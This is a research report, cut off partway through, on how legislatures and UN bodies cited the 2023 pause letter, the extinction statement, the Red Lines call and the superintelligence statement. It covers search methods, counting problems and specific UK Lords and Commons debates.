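# Citations of AI pause letters and superintelligence-ban statements in official documents, 2023 to 2026

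## The statements, the documents that cite them, and what a citation can mean

Since March 2023, scientists, company heads and public figures have signed several short public statements about the dangers of advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, sponsored the two most demanding. An open letter in March 2023 called on laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. A statement in October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Legislators, expert witnesses, parliamentary researchers and United Nations officials have since mentioned such statements in their own documents.

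Mentions of these letters and statements in official documents are among the few signs of their influence that an outsider can look up, but it is easy to read too much into them. A senator who quotes an open letter may be acting on it, may have come to see AI differently after reading it, or may just have wanted a good line for a speech she would have given anyway. No complete tally of the mentions seems to exist.

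### The four statements

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), or the pause letter, is dated 22 March 2023, although press coverage came about a week later. It called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the letter said, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium".

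The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) that a pause would affect only "a very small pool of actors" and would leave alone other AI research and products already on the market. Institute staff wrote the letter after consulting the heads of several nonprofits and researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signers first saw it when the Institute asked them to sign.

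Lower down, the letter contains a second and less famous set of requests. Developers, the signers wrote, must work with policymakers to speed up the governance of AI, and this should include at a minimum:

- new regulatory authorities for AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarking and other ways of telling real content from synthetic
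- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption

Fortune (2023) reported several of these simply as things governments should do, which is probably how most officials have read them too.

The split matters because a politician can adopt the second list and reject the pause. Liability rules, audits and regulators were ordinary proposals by 2023; the European Commission had published its draft AI Act two years earlier. A minister who funds safety research and rules out a moratorium has done something the signers wanted, but might have done it without the letter. The Institute also published a separate policy paper, *Policymaking in the Pause*, on 12 April 2023. An official who cites that paper is citing the Institute's recommendations, which the letter's signers did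 not sign.

The extinction statement is much shorter. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", on a level with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. It does not call for a pause, propose any other policy or name an addressee. The center, a San Francisco nonprofit, announced the statement on 30 May 2023 in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of laboratories that the pause letter would have stopped.

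The extinction statement belongs in a search for citations of the pause letter because speakers often cite the two together or confuse them. They came out within about ten weeks of each other, and Bengio and Russell helped produce one and signed the other. A legislator who says that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind want a pause has confused the two. The extinction statement is also cited as background to proposals unrelated to a pause. Roll Call's mid-2024 article *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* uses it to introduce several congressional ideas about oversight and licensing. The article also names Representative Ted Lieu of California as a signer. He was then promoting a measure that would have kept a human involved in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

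The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed on 22 September 2025, timed for the UN General Assembly. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage it. The signers urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. A red line here is a prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The organisers offer examples, such as handing nuclear launch authority to an AI system, but endorse none of them, so an official can support the call without having any specific prohibition in mind.

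Several of the call's signers sit in legislatures, or did when they signed. They include Brando Benifei and Sergey Lagodinsky of the European Parliament, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron of the UK House of Lords, and the California state senator Scott Wiener. If one of them cites the call in a debate, that is weak evidence that it reached anyone new.

The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* a month later, on 22 October 2025. Its signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific agreement that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The statement does not specify who should impose the prohibition or on whom. The headline of Nolan (2025), *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI labs*, presents the laboratories as the addressee,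 although the statement does not.

The word "ban" is itself disputed. In the launch release, which the Institute's site now dates to March 2026, Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, quotes Russell, a signer, as calling the statement "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter called it a moratorium. The statement uses the word "prohibition", so an official who calls it a "ban" is not misquoting it, though the term conflicts with Russell's description.

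Signature counts are hard to interpret without their dates. Launch-day coverage of the superintelligence statement, such as AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), reported hundreds of signatures. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, published in the following weeks, reported about ninety times as many.

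| Statement | Date of count | Signatures | Where the count appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | 29 March 2023 | over 1,100 | Fortune |
| Pause letter | 3 August 2026 | 31,810 | Future of Life Institute, letter's page |
| Extinction statement | – | no total given | Center for AI Safety |
| Red Lines call | 30 July 2026 | over 300 people, over 90 organisations | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* |
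| Superintelligence statement | 22 October 2025 | over 700 | AFP |
| Superintelligence statement | autumn 2025 | almost 65,000 | Future of Life Institute, newsletter |
| Superintelligence statement | 26 July 2026 | 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō | Future of Life Institute, statement's own site |
| Superintelligence statement | 3 August 2026 | 134,015 | Future of Life Institute, side box on the pause letter's page |

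In the summer of 2026, the Institute's two sites differed by more than 60,000 signatures for the same statement, and an official could have quoted either number in good faith. The totals also measure different things, because the Red Lines organisers review every name and invite only people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement", while anyone can sign the Institute's texts. Early counts of the pause letter are also somewhat suspect, because the Institute admitted that pranksters had added false names before the official release.

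### Official documents and their force

In this report, an official document is a text that a legislature, a government or an intergovernmental body issues or enters in its record. Researchers who study policy citations often use a broader definition. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) explains that Overton, a database many of them use, also includes documents from think tanks and campaigning organisations. By that definition, a paper by the Future of Life Institute could count as a policy document citing the Institute's own letter.

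Even under the narrower definition, documents vary widely in who writes them and what force they have. One member writes a floor speech, usually with an aide's help, and it binds nobody. A member also writes a parliamentary question, but a minister (or, in the European Parliament, often the European Commission) replies, and civil servants have normally drafted the reply. The reply has no legal force, but it is more informative than the question because it puts the government's or Commission's position on the record, while the question shows only what one member wanted to ask.

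Witness testimony comes mostly from outsiders. A committee invites them and publishes what they submit, but publication does not imply endorsement, and a witness may well work for the organisation that wrote the letter being cited. Staff briefings are written by nonpartisan researchers, at the Congressional Research Service in Washington or the House of Commons Library in London, to inform members about a debate. If a briefing cites the pause letter, a researcher thought members should know about it, but the citation does not show whether any member agreed with it.

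Bills need more care because one bill can contain two different kinds of text. The operative text contains the commands, such as creating an agency, forbidding a practice or spending money. It becomes law only if the legislature enacts it, and agencies and courts must then interpret it, as Killion (2022) describes for the US Congress in *Understanding Federal Legislation*. The findings clause comes before the commands and states the facts that the legislature believes justify them. Colorado's legislative lawyers, in LegiSource's *The OLLS Hereby Finds and Declares That You Should Read This Article*, describe such declarations as the "why" of a bill, sometimes with supporting data.

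A bill's findings clause is a natural place for a citation. The California Globe's *Are Legislative Findings and Declarations Necessary in Legislation?* gives the example of a California bill that opens with the title and date of a Legislative Analyst's Office report on prisons, and a drafter could cite the pause letter the same way. Such statements confer no power and determine no rights, according to another California Globe article, and courts turn to them only when the statute is ambiguous. Even this limited use depends on the bill being enacted, and most bills in the US Congress are not. The findings in a bill that dies still record what its sponsors were willing to endorse.

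Secretariat staff or appointed experts write most United Nations reports, which member states are free to ignore. A General Assembly resolution carries more political weight because governments negotiate and adopt its text, but on matters such as AI it is a non-binding recommendation.

### Citation and allusion

A citation is a passage that names one of the four statements, quotes it, or describes it closely enough for a reader to identify it. "More than a thousand experts asked in March 2023 for a six-month pause" is a citation, even though it doesn't give a title. An allusion repeats a statement's idea or wording without identifying the statement. A minister who ranks AI "alongside pandemics and nuclear war" without crediting anyone is very probably alluding to the extinction statement.

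Most allusions are harder to trace to a particular text. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell speech to the General Assembly in September 2026. Those two words alone are an allusion at most. The idea resembles the pause letter's, but by then other groups were promoting it too. The pledge in Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, for instance, asks for "a global slowdown through international agreements", and the Center for AI Safety promised to deliver its signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. An official who mentions "experts calling for a slowdown" in late 2026 might have any of several texts in mind, or no particular text.

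The phrase "red lines" is an even weaker sign of a citation, because it was in use well before the call that took it as a title. The organisers themselves point to a 2024 statement from Beijing in which scientists proposed several red lines. In their account of progress since the launch, they also list Pope Francis among the leaders who have supported binding international guardrails on AI. Francis died in April 2025, five months before the launch, so his support could not have been a response to the call.

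A sponsor's report that an official body used its statement is not a citation either. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its FAQs that UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, had "leveraged" the pause letter, but only UNESCO's own text could establish that.

### Three kinds of use

The usual vocabulary for what a citation does comes from research on how governments use social science. Carol Weiss distinguished seven meanings of "using" research in a 1979 paper, which AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises. Later scholars mostly work with three. *Looking both ways* (Newson, King and colleagues, 2018), a review of 144 empirical studies in health policy, defines these three largely in the usual way. The examples that follow are invented.

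Instrumental use means that officials use a source to decide what a policy does. For example, a committee that cannot decide which systems a licensing bill should cover might read the pause letter and require a licence for any system more powerful than GPT-4.

In conceptual use, a source changes how officials understand a problem without determining any particular decision. For example, a minister who has always treated AI as a question about jobs might read the extinction statement and begin raising AI with her security advisers, with no specific measure in mind. Weiss thought officials used research more to orient themselves to a problem than to solve it. Conaway, who has worked between research and policy, says educators tend to miss this point.

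Symbolic use is citation in support of a position that the official already holds. For example, a senator who introduced a licensing bill in 2022 might quote the pause letter in a 2023 speech for the bill without changing the bill itself. An opponent who reads the letter aloud to ridicule it also uses it symbolically. Weiss saw some value in symbolic use, observing that research is more likely to make a difference when partisans are ready to fight for it.

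Weiss was writing about studies, which have findings, so the categories fit open letters imperfectly. A letter consists mainly of a request and a list of names. Officials can adopt the request or borrow the authority of the names, which is much easier. The wording of a citation doesn't reveal which use it belongs to. Newson and colleagues point out that symbolic use is hard to identify because it depends on intent. The committee, the minister and the senator could all have written the same sentence about the same letter for different purposes.

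## How citations are counted, and how the counts go wrong

A database search can't count instrumental or symbolic uses, because the wording of a citation doesn't reveal its purpose. Citations are easier to count, since each one is a passage in a known document that a second reader can look up and disagree about. No tally had been published as of December 2026, so anyone who wants a number has to build it from general search tools. For a single debate in the House of Lords, the count ranges from zero to fourteen depending on the method.

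A workable procedure goes roughly like this:

1. List the records to search, and note the date of each search.
2. Search for names first, then for descriptions, then for topic words.
3. Read every hit in context and copy out the passage.
4. Merge duplicates.
5. Have two people separately decide which passages are citations, and of which statement.
6. Report the count with its unit, and compare it with the number of places where a citation could have appeared.

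### Choosing the records

No database covers every legislature. The main one for the US Congress is GovInfo, the Government Publishing Office's free site, which keeps hearings, bills, committee reports and the Congressional Record (the transcript of floor debates) in separate collections. The main one for the UK Parliament is Hansard, the official report of what members say in both Houses. Hansard searches cover only the last five years by default. A default search in December 2026 still goes back to before the pause letter, but from spring 2028 it will start to miss the earliest reactions to the letter.

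State bills are more scattered, since each of the fifty state legislatures publishes its own. The United Nations keeps its resolutions and reports in a digital library, which often has the same document in six languages.

Two research databases appear to offer a faster way to count citations. The first is AGORA, a collection of AI laws, regulations and standards that researchers at Georgetown and Purdue universities launched in 2024. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, AGORA aims to include every federal law on AI proposed or enacted in the United States since 2020, with a lag of a few months. Its staff collect state and foreign documents as they come across them, so a low count for California or Brazil would be weak evidence that official documents there rarely cite the letters and statements.

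Arnold, Schiff and colleagues explain in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* that AGORA's screeners reject a document that mentions AI only in passing or in "findings of Congress". This rule probably excludes few bills that cite the pause letter, because a bill that cites it in its findings is likely to regulate AI in its operative text and so qualify. But annotators choose a document's thematic tags from its operative text alone, so browsing by tag will not turn up citations in findings clauses.

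The full text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) is much more useful. The dataset was last updated on 16 June, as version 1.30.0. It splits most documents into segments, and annotators flag those with no operative text, such as preambles. Searching only the flagged segments for "open letter" would quickly check the findings clauses of several years of federal bills. The copies are unofficial and sometimes out of date, so any hit needs checking on Congress's own site.

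The other shortcut is the policy database Overton. The University of Hull's *Overton Index* puts its size at over 21 million documents, and Linnaeus University's *Overton* lists parliamentary transcripts among them. Its automatic citation counts are close to useless here because Overton built them to find references to scholarship. Overton's *How are scholarly references matched in policy documents?* explains that the software breaks a text into chunks, usually paragraphs, looks in each for signs of a reference, such as italics, author names, journal titles and phrases like "et al.", and scores what it finds. A senator's mention of "that letter from a thousand scientists" has none of these signs, so the software would miss it.

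*Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* points out that, even for scholarship, Overton's matching favours precision over recall, so it is more likely to miss a real reference than to record a false one. By June 2025 the software had found scholarly references in only 7.7% of Overton's documents, and references to other policy documents in 10.6%. Overton's full-text search is more useful, but the user has to remove think tanks and campaign groups from the results by hand. For example, RUSI, a London defence think tank, published a commentary in which a peer retiring from the House of Lords compares the threat from superintelligent AI to nuclear war. The commentary is not an official document, even though its author sat in a legislature.

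Counts by country can also mislead, because Overton assigns a document to the place where it collected the text, which may differ from where the authors work.

### Choosing the search terms

It is safest to search for narrow terms first and broad ones last. The first searches are for names: the four titles, "Future of Life" and "Center for AI Safety", which a British transcriber may well spell "Centre". The next are for descriptions, such as "six-month pause", "open letter", "prominent figures" or "public buy-in". The last are for topic words, such as "moratorium", "superintelligence" and "red lines". Topic words are useless for counting citations, but they help find debates that should be read in full.

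Small differences in search syntax change the results considerably. GovInfo treats a space between two words as "and", so an unquoted search for pause letter can return any document that contains both words anywhere. A congressional hearing may run to hundreds of pages, with letters from interested groups printed at the back, so it will probably contain both words even if it never mentions a pause letter. Quotation marks fix this by requiring the exact phrase. A proximity search is less strict. For example, `superintelligence near/20 prohibition` finds documents in which the two words appear within twenty words of each other.

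A search for one form of a word can also miss documents that use another. In the Congressional Record of the 105th Congress, in the late 1990s, one document contained "telecommuter", five contained "telecommuters" and 43 contained "telecommuting". An asterisk stands for any ending, so a search for `prohibit*` finds both "prohibition" and "prohibiting".

GovInfo records both the date of a hearing and the date its transcript was published, and counts should use the hearing date. A search for transcripts published after March 2023 would include hearings from 2022, which could not have cited the pause letter. Including them would not change the number of citations, but it would inflate the number of hearings that the citations are compared with.

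### Units, duplicates and denominators

Suppose three senators mention the pause letter at one hearing, one of them twice, and a witness attaches a copy to her testimony. That is one document, four people and five passages. All three numbers are correct, but the headlines "five citations" and "one hearing" will seem inconsistent.

The databases also count different units. A GovInfo search for hearings returns documents, while a Hansard search returns individual contributions by members. Adding the two totals would give American hearings far too little weight. It is best to record each passage with its speaker, date and document, because anyone can later total the passages by speaker or document but can't recover the passages from those totals.

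Each passage should count once, however many copies exist. Overton lists four ways the same document can enter its database twice: its author's website and an aggregator both host it, two organisations publish it jointly, an updated version appears at a new address, or it is translated. Most policy documents have no unique identifier, so the company finds it hard to merge the copies without also merging different documents that look alike.

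Legislatures also produce duplicates. The Congressional Record has a daily edition and a later bound edition with somewhat revised text, and GovInfo keeps them as separate collections. A bill may appear as introduced, as amended and as passed. A sensible rule is to count the earliest official version and note whether the citation survives in later ones. Companion bills in the House and Senate are harder, but they have different sponsors, so it seems right to count both and note that they share a text.

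The version also matters for spoken evidence. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights publishes transcripts before members and witnesses have had a chance to correct them, and asks for corrections within 14 days. If a witness names the wrong letter, the mistake might appear in the first version but not in the corrected one.

A denominator is the number of places where a citation could have appeared. Twenty citations would be a lot in fifty debates about AI but very few in five thousand. The period should start when the statement came out, since no debate before 22 October 2025 could have cited the superintelligence statement. Choosing a denominator that fits the question also helps. To learn how familiar members of the Lords are with the statement, one might divide the number of citations by the number of Lords contributions after that date that mention superintelligence. Dividing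 by every speech in the chamber, including those on fisheries, would produce a tiny percentage of little use for understanding AI policy.

### One debate, counted four ways

On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked the UK government what plans it had to propose an international moratorium on developing superintelligent AI. Eleven members spoke in the short debate that followed, including the minister who replied. A government whip also interrupted to remind speakers of the four-minute limit, so a program that counts names in the transcript will find twelve.

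Parallel Parliament (2026) and Westminster Brief both republish the debate from Hansard. Their wording is identical in the two passages that matter most for the count. Both copies also contain the same typing error, "North Kore" for North Korea, which suggests that the error came from Hansard. The matching text shows that neither site has altered the words, but not whether Hansard has since corrected them, so a published count should quote the official page.

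A search for "Future of Life" finds no matches in either copy of the debate, so counting this way gives zero citations of the pause letter or the superintelligence statement.

Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee cited the superintelligence statement without giving its title or sponsor. She told the House that "800 prominent figures and more than 100,000 members of civil society" had recently signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was scientific and public consensus. Of the four texts, only the superintelligence statement fits that description. Her total is well above the one on the statement's own site six months later, so a checker who relied on signature totals could have misidentified the statement.

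Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, is the difficult case. He named the Red Lines call, which he had signed, and said it asks for red lines that include prohibiting superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Those are the two conditions in the superintelligence statement, and "strong public buy-in" is its exact wording. But the Red Lines call endorses no specific prohibition. Somebody seems to have conflated the two texts, perhaps while drafting the speech.

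On a strict reading, a passage counts for a statement only if the speaker doesn't credit the words to a different statement. Foster's passage then counts for the superintelligence statement, and Clement-Jones's counts only for the Red Lines call. On a loose reading, recognisable content is enough, so the superintelligence statement gets two citations instead of one. The strict figure is better as a headline, because a reader who checks the passages won't find one credited to a different statement. The loose figure is still worth keeping, because it shows that the superintelligence statement's wording had reached a member who either didn't know or didn't remember where it came from.

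| Method | Result | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Search for "Future of Life" | 0 | none |
| Search for "Global Call for AI Red Lines" | 1 passage | Clement-Jones |
| Strict reading, superintelligence statement | 1 passage | Foster |
| Loose reading, superintelligence statement | 2 passages | Foster, Clement-Jones |
| Search for the exact word "moratorium" | 11 occurrences | 8 speakers |
| Search for `moratori*` | 14 occurrences | 9 speakers |

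The word "moratorium" appears eleven times in Parallel Parliament's copy, from eight speakers. Westminster Brief's copy leaves out Hunt's formal question and starts with his speech, so the same search finds ten there. Including plurals adds Lord Patel, who said "moratoriums" twice, and one "moratoria" from Clement-Jones. Only Lord Stevenson and the minister did not use any form of the word.

None of those fourteen occurrences is a citation. The question itself contained the word "moratorium", so members could hardly discuss it without using the word. Hunt, Foster, Lord Strasburger and the Bishop of Hereford wanted a moratorium. Baroness Neville-Jones thought one desirable but impossible in the short term. Lord Tarassenko called a moratorium unenforceable, Patel said moratoriums would not work, and Lord Markham feared that a one-sided moratorium would hand the lead to North Korea or al-Qaeda.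 A chart of "moratorium" mentions would count Hunt and Markham twice each, despite their disagreement.

Nobody in the debate cited the pause letter or the extinction statement. Foster asked the minister to recognise extinction risk from superintelligent AI as a national security priority, which is at most an allusion to the extinction statement. The absence of the pause letter is a little surprising, since members were more likely to bring up its call for a six-month halt in this debate than in any other. They may have had newer material. Hunt and Foster both brought up remarks that Demis Hassabis had made at Davos the week before, supporting a pause if everyone else joined in.

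Two of eleven speakers cited at least one of the four statements. That proportion can't be applied to the Lords as a whole, because Hunt's question set the topic and, to some extent, determined who attended. Foster mentioned that it was the House's second debate on the matter within a month, so even a modest study would need to include the other one. She and Hunt both thanked ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, for its support. If a campaign helps several speakers in one debate, their citations are not quite independent.

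### Hits that are not citations

In the US Congress during 2025 and 2026, "moratorium" often meant a bar on state AI laws. The House passed a budget bill in May 2025 that would have stopped states from enforcing many such laws for ten years, and the Senate took the provision out in July. Members who opposed "the AI moratorium" that summer were defending regulation against supporters who wanted less of it. A program that scored each use of the word as interest in the pause letter would therefore get many speakers' positions backwards. The other common meaning was a halt to building data centres, which people support for reasons such as electricity bills. Adding "superintelligence" or "training" to the search removes many of these false matches, though one speech can discuss state laws, data centres and a pause on training.

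The word "pause" causes a similar problem. Hunt's account of Hassabis at Davos contains the phrase "a pause in AI development", which refers to something Hassabis said there in January 2026, but a careless reader could easily count it as a citation of the pause letter.

Searching for sponsors' names also produces false hits, because sponsors do other work. The Future of Life Institute, for example, publishes policy papers, sends witnesses and tracks legislation. Arnold and colleagues mention it in a footnote that lists groups compiling AI laws and does not refer to any letter. An official report could easily do the same.

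Similar campaigns cause the last kind of confusion. Clement-Jones also praised ControlAI's UK campaign, which he said had the backing of more than 100 parliamentarians. Its proposals include a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence. A search for "superintelligence" near words like "ban" would find that passage. The campaign closely resembles the Future of Life Institute's statement, but it has a different text and different supporters.

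### Citations that a search misses

Paraphrase is probably the largest source of missed citations, as Foster's speech shows. The proximity search above, `superintelligence near/20 prohibition`, would have found her speech if Hansard had accepted GovInfo's syntax, but it would have missed Clement-Jones, who said "prohibiting". No list of terms will cover every speaker's wording, so the only real check is to read some debates in full and count the citations the searches missed, which gives at least a rough idea of the error.

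The text version of a printed hearing omits scanned images, which appear only in the PDF, according to GovInfo's *Congressional Hearings*. Members and witnesses often submit outside material for the record, and some of it is included as a scan. If a senator entered the whole pause letter as a scanned exhibit, a search of the text version could miss it, even though it would be a stronger citation than a passing mention.

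Publication is also slow. According to GovInfo, most hearings are published two months to two years after they take place, and some never appear there because the committee decides whether to publish them. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee tells readers to allow six months to a year for its own hearings. A search in December 2026 could miss a hearing from early 2025 and will almost certainly miss one from November 2026.

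The delay distorts comparisons between the statements. Officials have had more than three and a half years to cite the pause letter, and Congress has printed many of the hearings from the first two. They have had a little over thirteen months to cite the superintelligence statement, and the hearings from that period are the most likely to be missing. A simple count of hearings would therefore make the newer statement look less noticed than it was. Committee websites help somewhat. The Homeland Security committee, for example, posts video, members' statements and witness testimony for most of its hearings. But members often refer to a letter in an unscripted question, and those exchanges appear only in the video, if at all.

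Even after a search finds a passage, two people may classify it differently. AGORA's staff tested this on their own task by giving 21 documents to two separate pairs of annotators, each of whom decided which of 77 thematic codes applied. Agreement averaged 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but fell to 0.43 for the worst code. The annotators had written definitions and examples to work from. Deciding whether a minister's vague remark about "leading experts" refers to the extinction statement seems at least as hard, so anyone publishing a count should include the passages and let readers judge the doubtful ones.

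### The nearest existing counts

Existing counts measure things other than citations of these letters and statements. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* examines 147 AI-related enactments by Congress from January 2020 to March 2025. Most commission studies, support AI work, bring people together or call for further plans, and few place concrete requirements on AI systems. About twice as many address risky characteristics of AI, such as poor security, as address actual harms.

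Most of the 147 documents come from the annual National Defense Authorization Acts, which AGORA's staff divide into separate documents by section. Congress therefore passed far fewer than 147 AI laws in the ordinary sense. The analysts coded what the provisions do but did not record which letters or reports they cite.

MIT's *AI Governance Map* automates more of the work, using language models to classify roughly 1,000 AGORA documents, mostly US federal proposals, by subject and other features. According to the project, the models tend to mark a document as covering a topic just because it contains language about governance. Similarly, a model used to check whether hearings cite the pause letter might count any passage about slowing AI down. Asking the model for the exact words and then reading them is an easy way to catch such errors.

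The closest thing to a census of American politicians' views on AI is a survey that one person ran for a few hundred dollars. Claude Sonnet 4.5, using web search, looked up public statements on AI by every sitting member of Congress. A second model, GPT-4o, then scored each member on three scales: how seriously they take artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as a person at most mental work), how much they worry that AI threatens humanity, and how much they see AI as a race with China. The survey's author compared the scores with a measure of each member's ideology.

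Roughly 20 members appeared to take AGI seriously, with no obvious split between the parties. The members most worried about a threat to humanity were mostly Democrats. The web search found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. They may have said nothing substantial, or the search may have missed what they said.

The author checked many of the quotations and found few errors, but called the scores noisy. The scores also depend on the wording of the second model's instructions. For the question about humanity, the second model was instructed to look for concern about the whole world and to leave out fears about the United States alone. A different instruction would have moved some members up or down.

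The survey measures attitudes rather than counting citations, and it draws on podcasts and press interviews as well as official records. A member can take AGI seriously and want to build it faster. Of the 21 members the survey lists as taking AGI seriously, seven are included mainly or only because they fear losing a race to China. A member can also cite the superintelligence statement in a hearing without agreeing with it.

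The quotations printed for those 21 members give a small hint of what a real count would find. None mentions any of the four statements by name. The nearest is from Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Democratic representative from Florida, who said that people involved in creating the technology call it an existential threat and that Congress might want to listen. Her remark would count as an allusion, since she could have meant the extinction statement, an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, or several things at once.

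## Speeches and questions in legislatures

At least sixteen passages in the UK Parliament's record cite one of the four statements. Seven cite the pause letter, five the extinction statement, two the superintelligence statement and two the Red Lines call. The figure comes from reading eight proceedings, not from a keyword search. These were two written questions from March 2023, a Lords debate that July, a Commons debate in December 2025 and four Lords sessions between 8 January and 3 February 2026. The figure counts each speaker once per statement per occasion.

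The true total is probably higher. The count leaves out the Commons' first general debate on AI, which Streetguide's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) dates to 29 June 2023. It also leaves out 2024, so the gap in that year is not evidence that legislators stopped citing the letters and statements.

Six of the seven citations of the pause letter date from 2023, while four of the five citations of the extinction statement date from December 2025 or later. In 2023 members and ministers treated the pause letter as a proposal that needed an answer, but the one peer who mentioned it in 2026 cited it as a warning.

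### The first reactions, 2023

On 30 March 2023, the day after the letter reached the newspapers, a member of the House of Commons asked whether the science secretary would respond to it. Paul Scully, a junior minister, replied on 17 April. In his answer, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he first wrote that people had questioned some of the signatures and that some researchers whose work the letter cited had apparently raised concerns. He then used the letter to support the government's plan for a central function to monitor AI risks, which he described as "aligned with the calls to action in FLI's letter".

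Scully's use of the letter was symbolic, as the dates show. The government published the white paper containing its plans on 29 March, so officials must have written it before the letter became news. Scully also listed a standards hub from 2022 and a policy roadmap from 2021. All of these match the letter's second, milder list of requests. He did not say whether the government would support a pause.

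On the same day, a member of the Lords asked what plans the government had to work with partners at the UN Security Council to pause advanced AI for six months. This is the only one of the sixteen passages in which someone presses the government to carry out the pause letter's main request. The Foreign Office's answer, in another Parallel Parliament entry, also came on 17 April. The department agreed that a "collaborative approach" was fundamental but did not mention a pause.

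Both answers contain nearly the same statement, that the letter was "not expressly targeted towards the UK or any other government". Officials in the two departments probably shared a draft, so the answers are better evidence of one government position than of two. The point is weak, since the signers also wanted governments to step in if the laboratories failed to act.

The House of Lords debated advanced AI on 24 July 2023. At least three of the 28 members who spoke cited one of the statements (Hansard, 2023). Lord Skidelsky, an economic historian, gave the pause letter the most attention. He quoted two passages but got two details wrong. He described the request as a "Government-imposed moratorium" on systems more powerful than ChatGPT, but the threshold was GPT-4 and the signers preferred that laboratories stop voluntarily.

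He then listed six proposals from the Future of Life Institute, including third-party audits, liability for harm and control of access to computing power, and called them "very sensible and very difficult". His wording of the proposals is closer to the Institute's policy paper of April 2023 than to the letter, so he or whoever briefed him had probably read both.

Skidelsky rejected the pause. He argued that no state has an incentive to stop work that promises a military advantage, so a pause midway was unrealistic and "the race itself has to stop". A table of purposes would list him as citing the letter to contrast it with his own position, which is correct but a little misleading, because he wanted international cooperation to end the race altogether, a bigger demand than six months' delay.

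Lord Clement-Jones mentioned the letter only to contrast it with a rival one. He said that more than 1,000 technologists had called for a moratorium in March, and that another 1,000 had called AI a force for good in July. He took this as a sign of how quickly opinion swung. Lord St John of Bletso spoke of "more and more calls for a moratorium", though he thought a moratorium was impossible. His remark is an allusion, since he did not identify any of the calls.

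Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, read out the whole extinction statement, named the Center for AI Safety as its host and listed the companies whose leaders had signed. "In other words, they are shouting 'Fire!'", he told the House. He asked for audits, risk assessments and incident reporting rather than a pause.

The minister, Viscount Camrose, replied that the planned central functions would monitor AI risks, "including existential risks, as raised by my noble friend Lord Fairfax". He credited Fairfax rather than the statement Fairfax had just read to him, so a researcher tracing the statement through government documents would be unable to follow it past this exchange.

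### A Commons debate, December 2025

Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025 in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. His speech, in Westminster Brief's *AI Safety*, quotes the extinction statement and correctly dates it to May 2023. He wanted an AI bill and perhaps a new select committee. He thanked two people from the campaign group PauseAI for helping him prepare, but did not cite the pause letter.

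Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, described the superintelligence statement seven weeks after its launch. According to Hansard (2025), he said that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had called for a prohibition on superintelligence research and development until there was "a broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and "with some degree of human and democratic control". He gave no title or sponsor, but the phrase "broad scientific consensus" matches the statement's text, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

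Lake gave the second condition as democratic control, but the statement requires strong public buy-in, meaning that people have to agree before the work goes ahead. The two differ because a government could control a technology that most voters did not want. Lake used the word "buy-in" two sentences later, but about the United States and China, whose agreement he thought a prohibition would need. He asked the government to bring them together at a safety summit, as it had done at Bletchley Park in 2023.

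This is the clearest case in the UK record of a member citing the superintelligence statement and asking ministers to act on it. Nobody who replied mentioned the statement. Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, said it was naive at best to think hostile states would observe international protocols on AI. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, acknowledged Lake's point and described the UK's work with allies on security standards, but did not address a prohibition. The debate ended with the usual non-binding resolution that the House had "considered AI safety".

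### The Lords debate of 8 January 2026

A month later Fairfax secured a debate in Grand Committee, where the Lords discuss business away from the main chamber. He asked how the government would keep advanced AI controllable, given a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous systems that may evade human control. Thirteen members spoke, including the minister, and four cited a statement, according to Hansard (2026). That proportion is much higher than in July 2023, but the difference probably reflects the topic more than the statements, because the earlier debate had ranged over health data, copyright and journalism.

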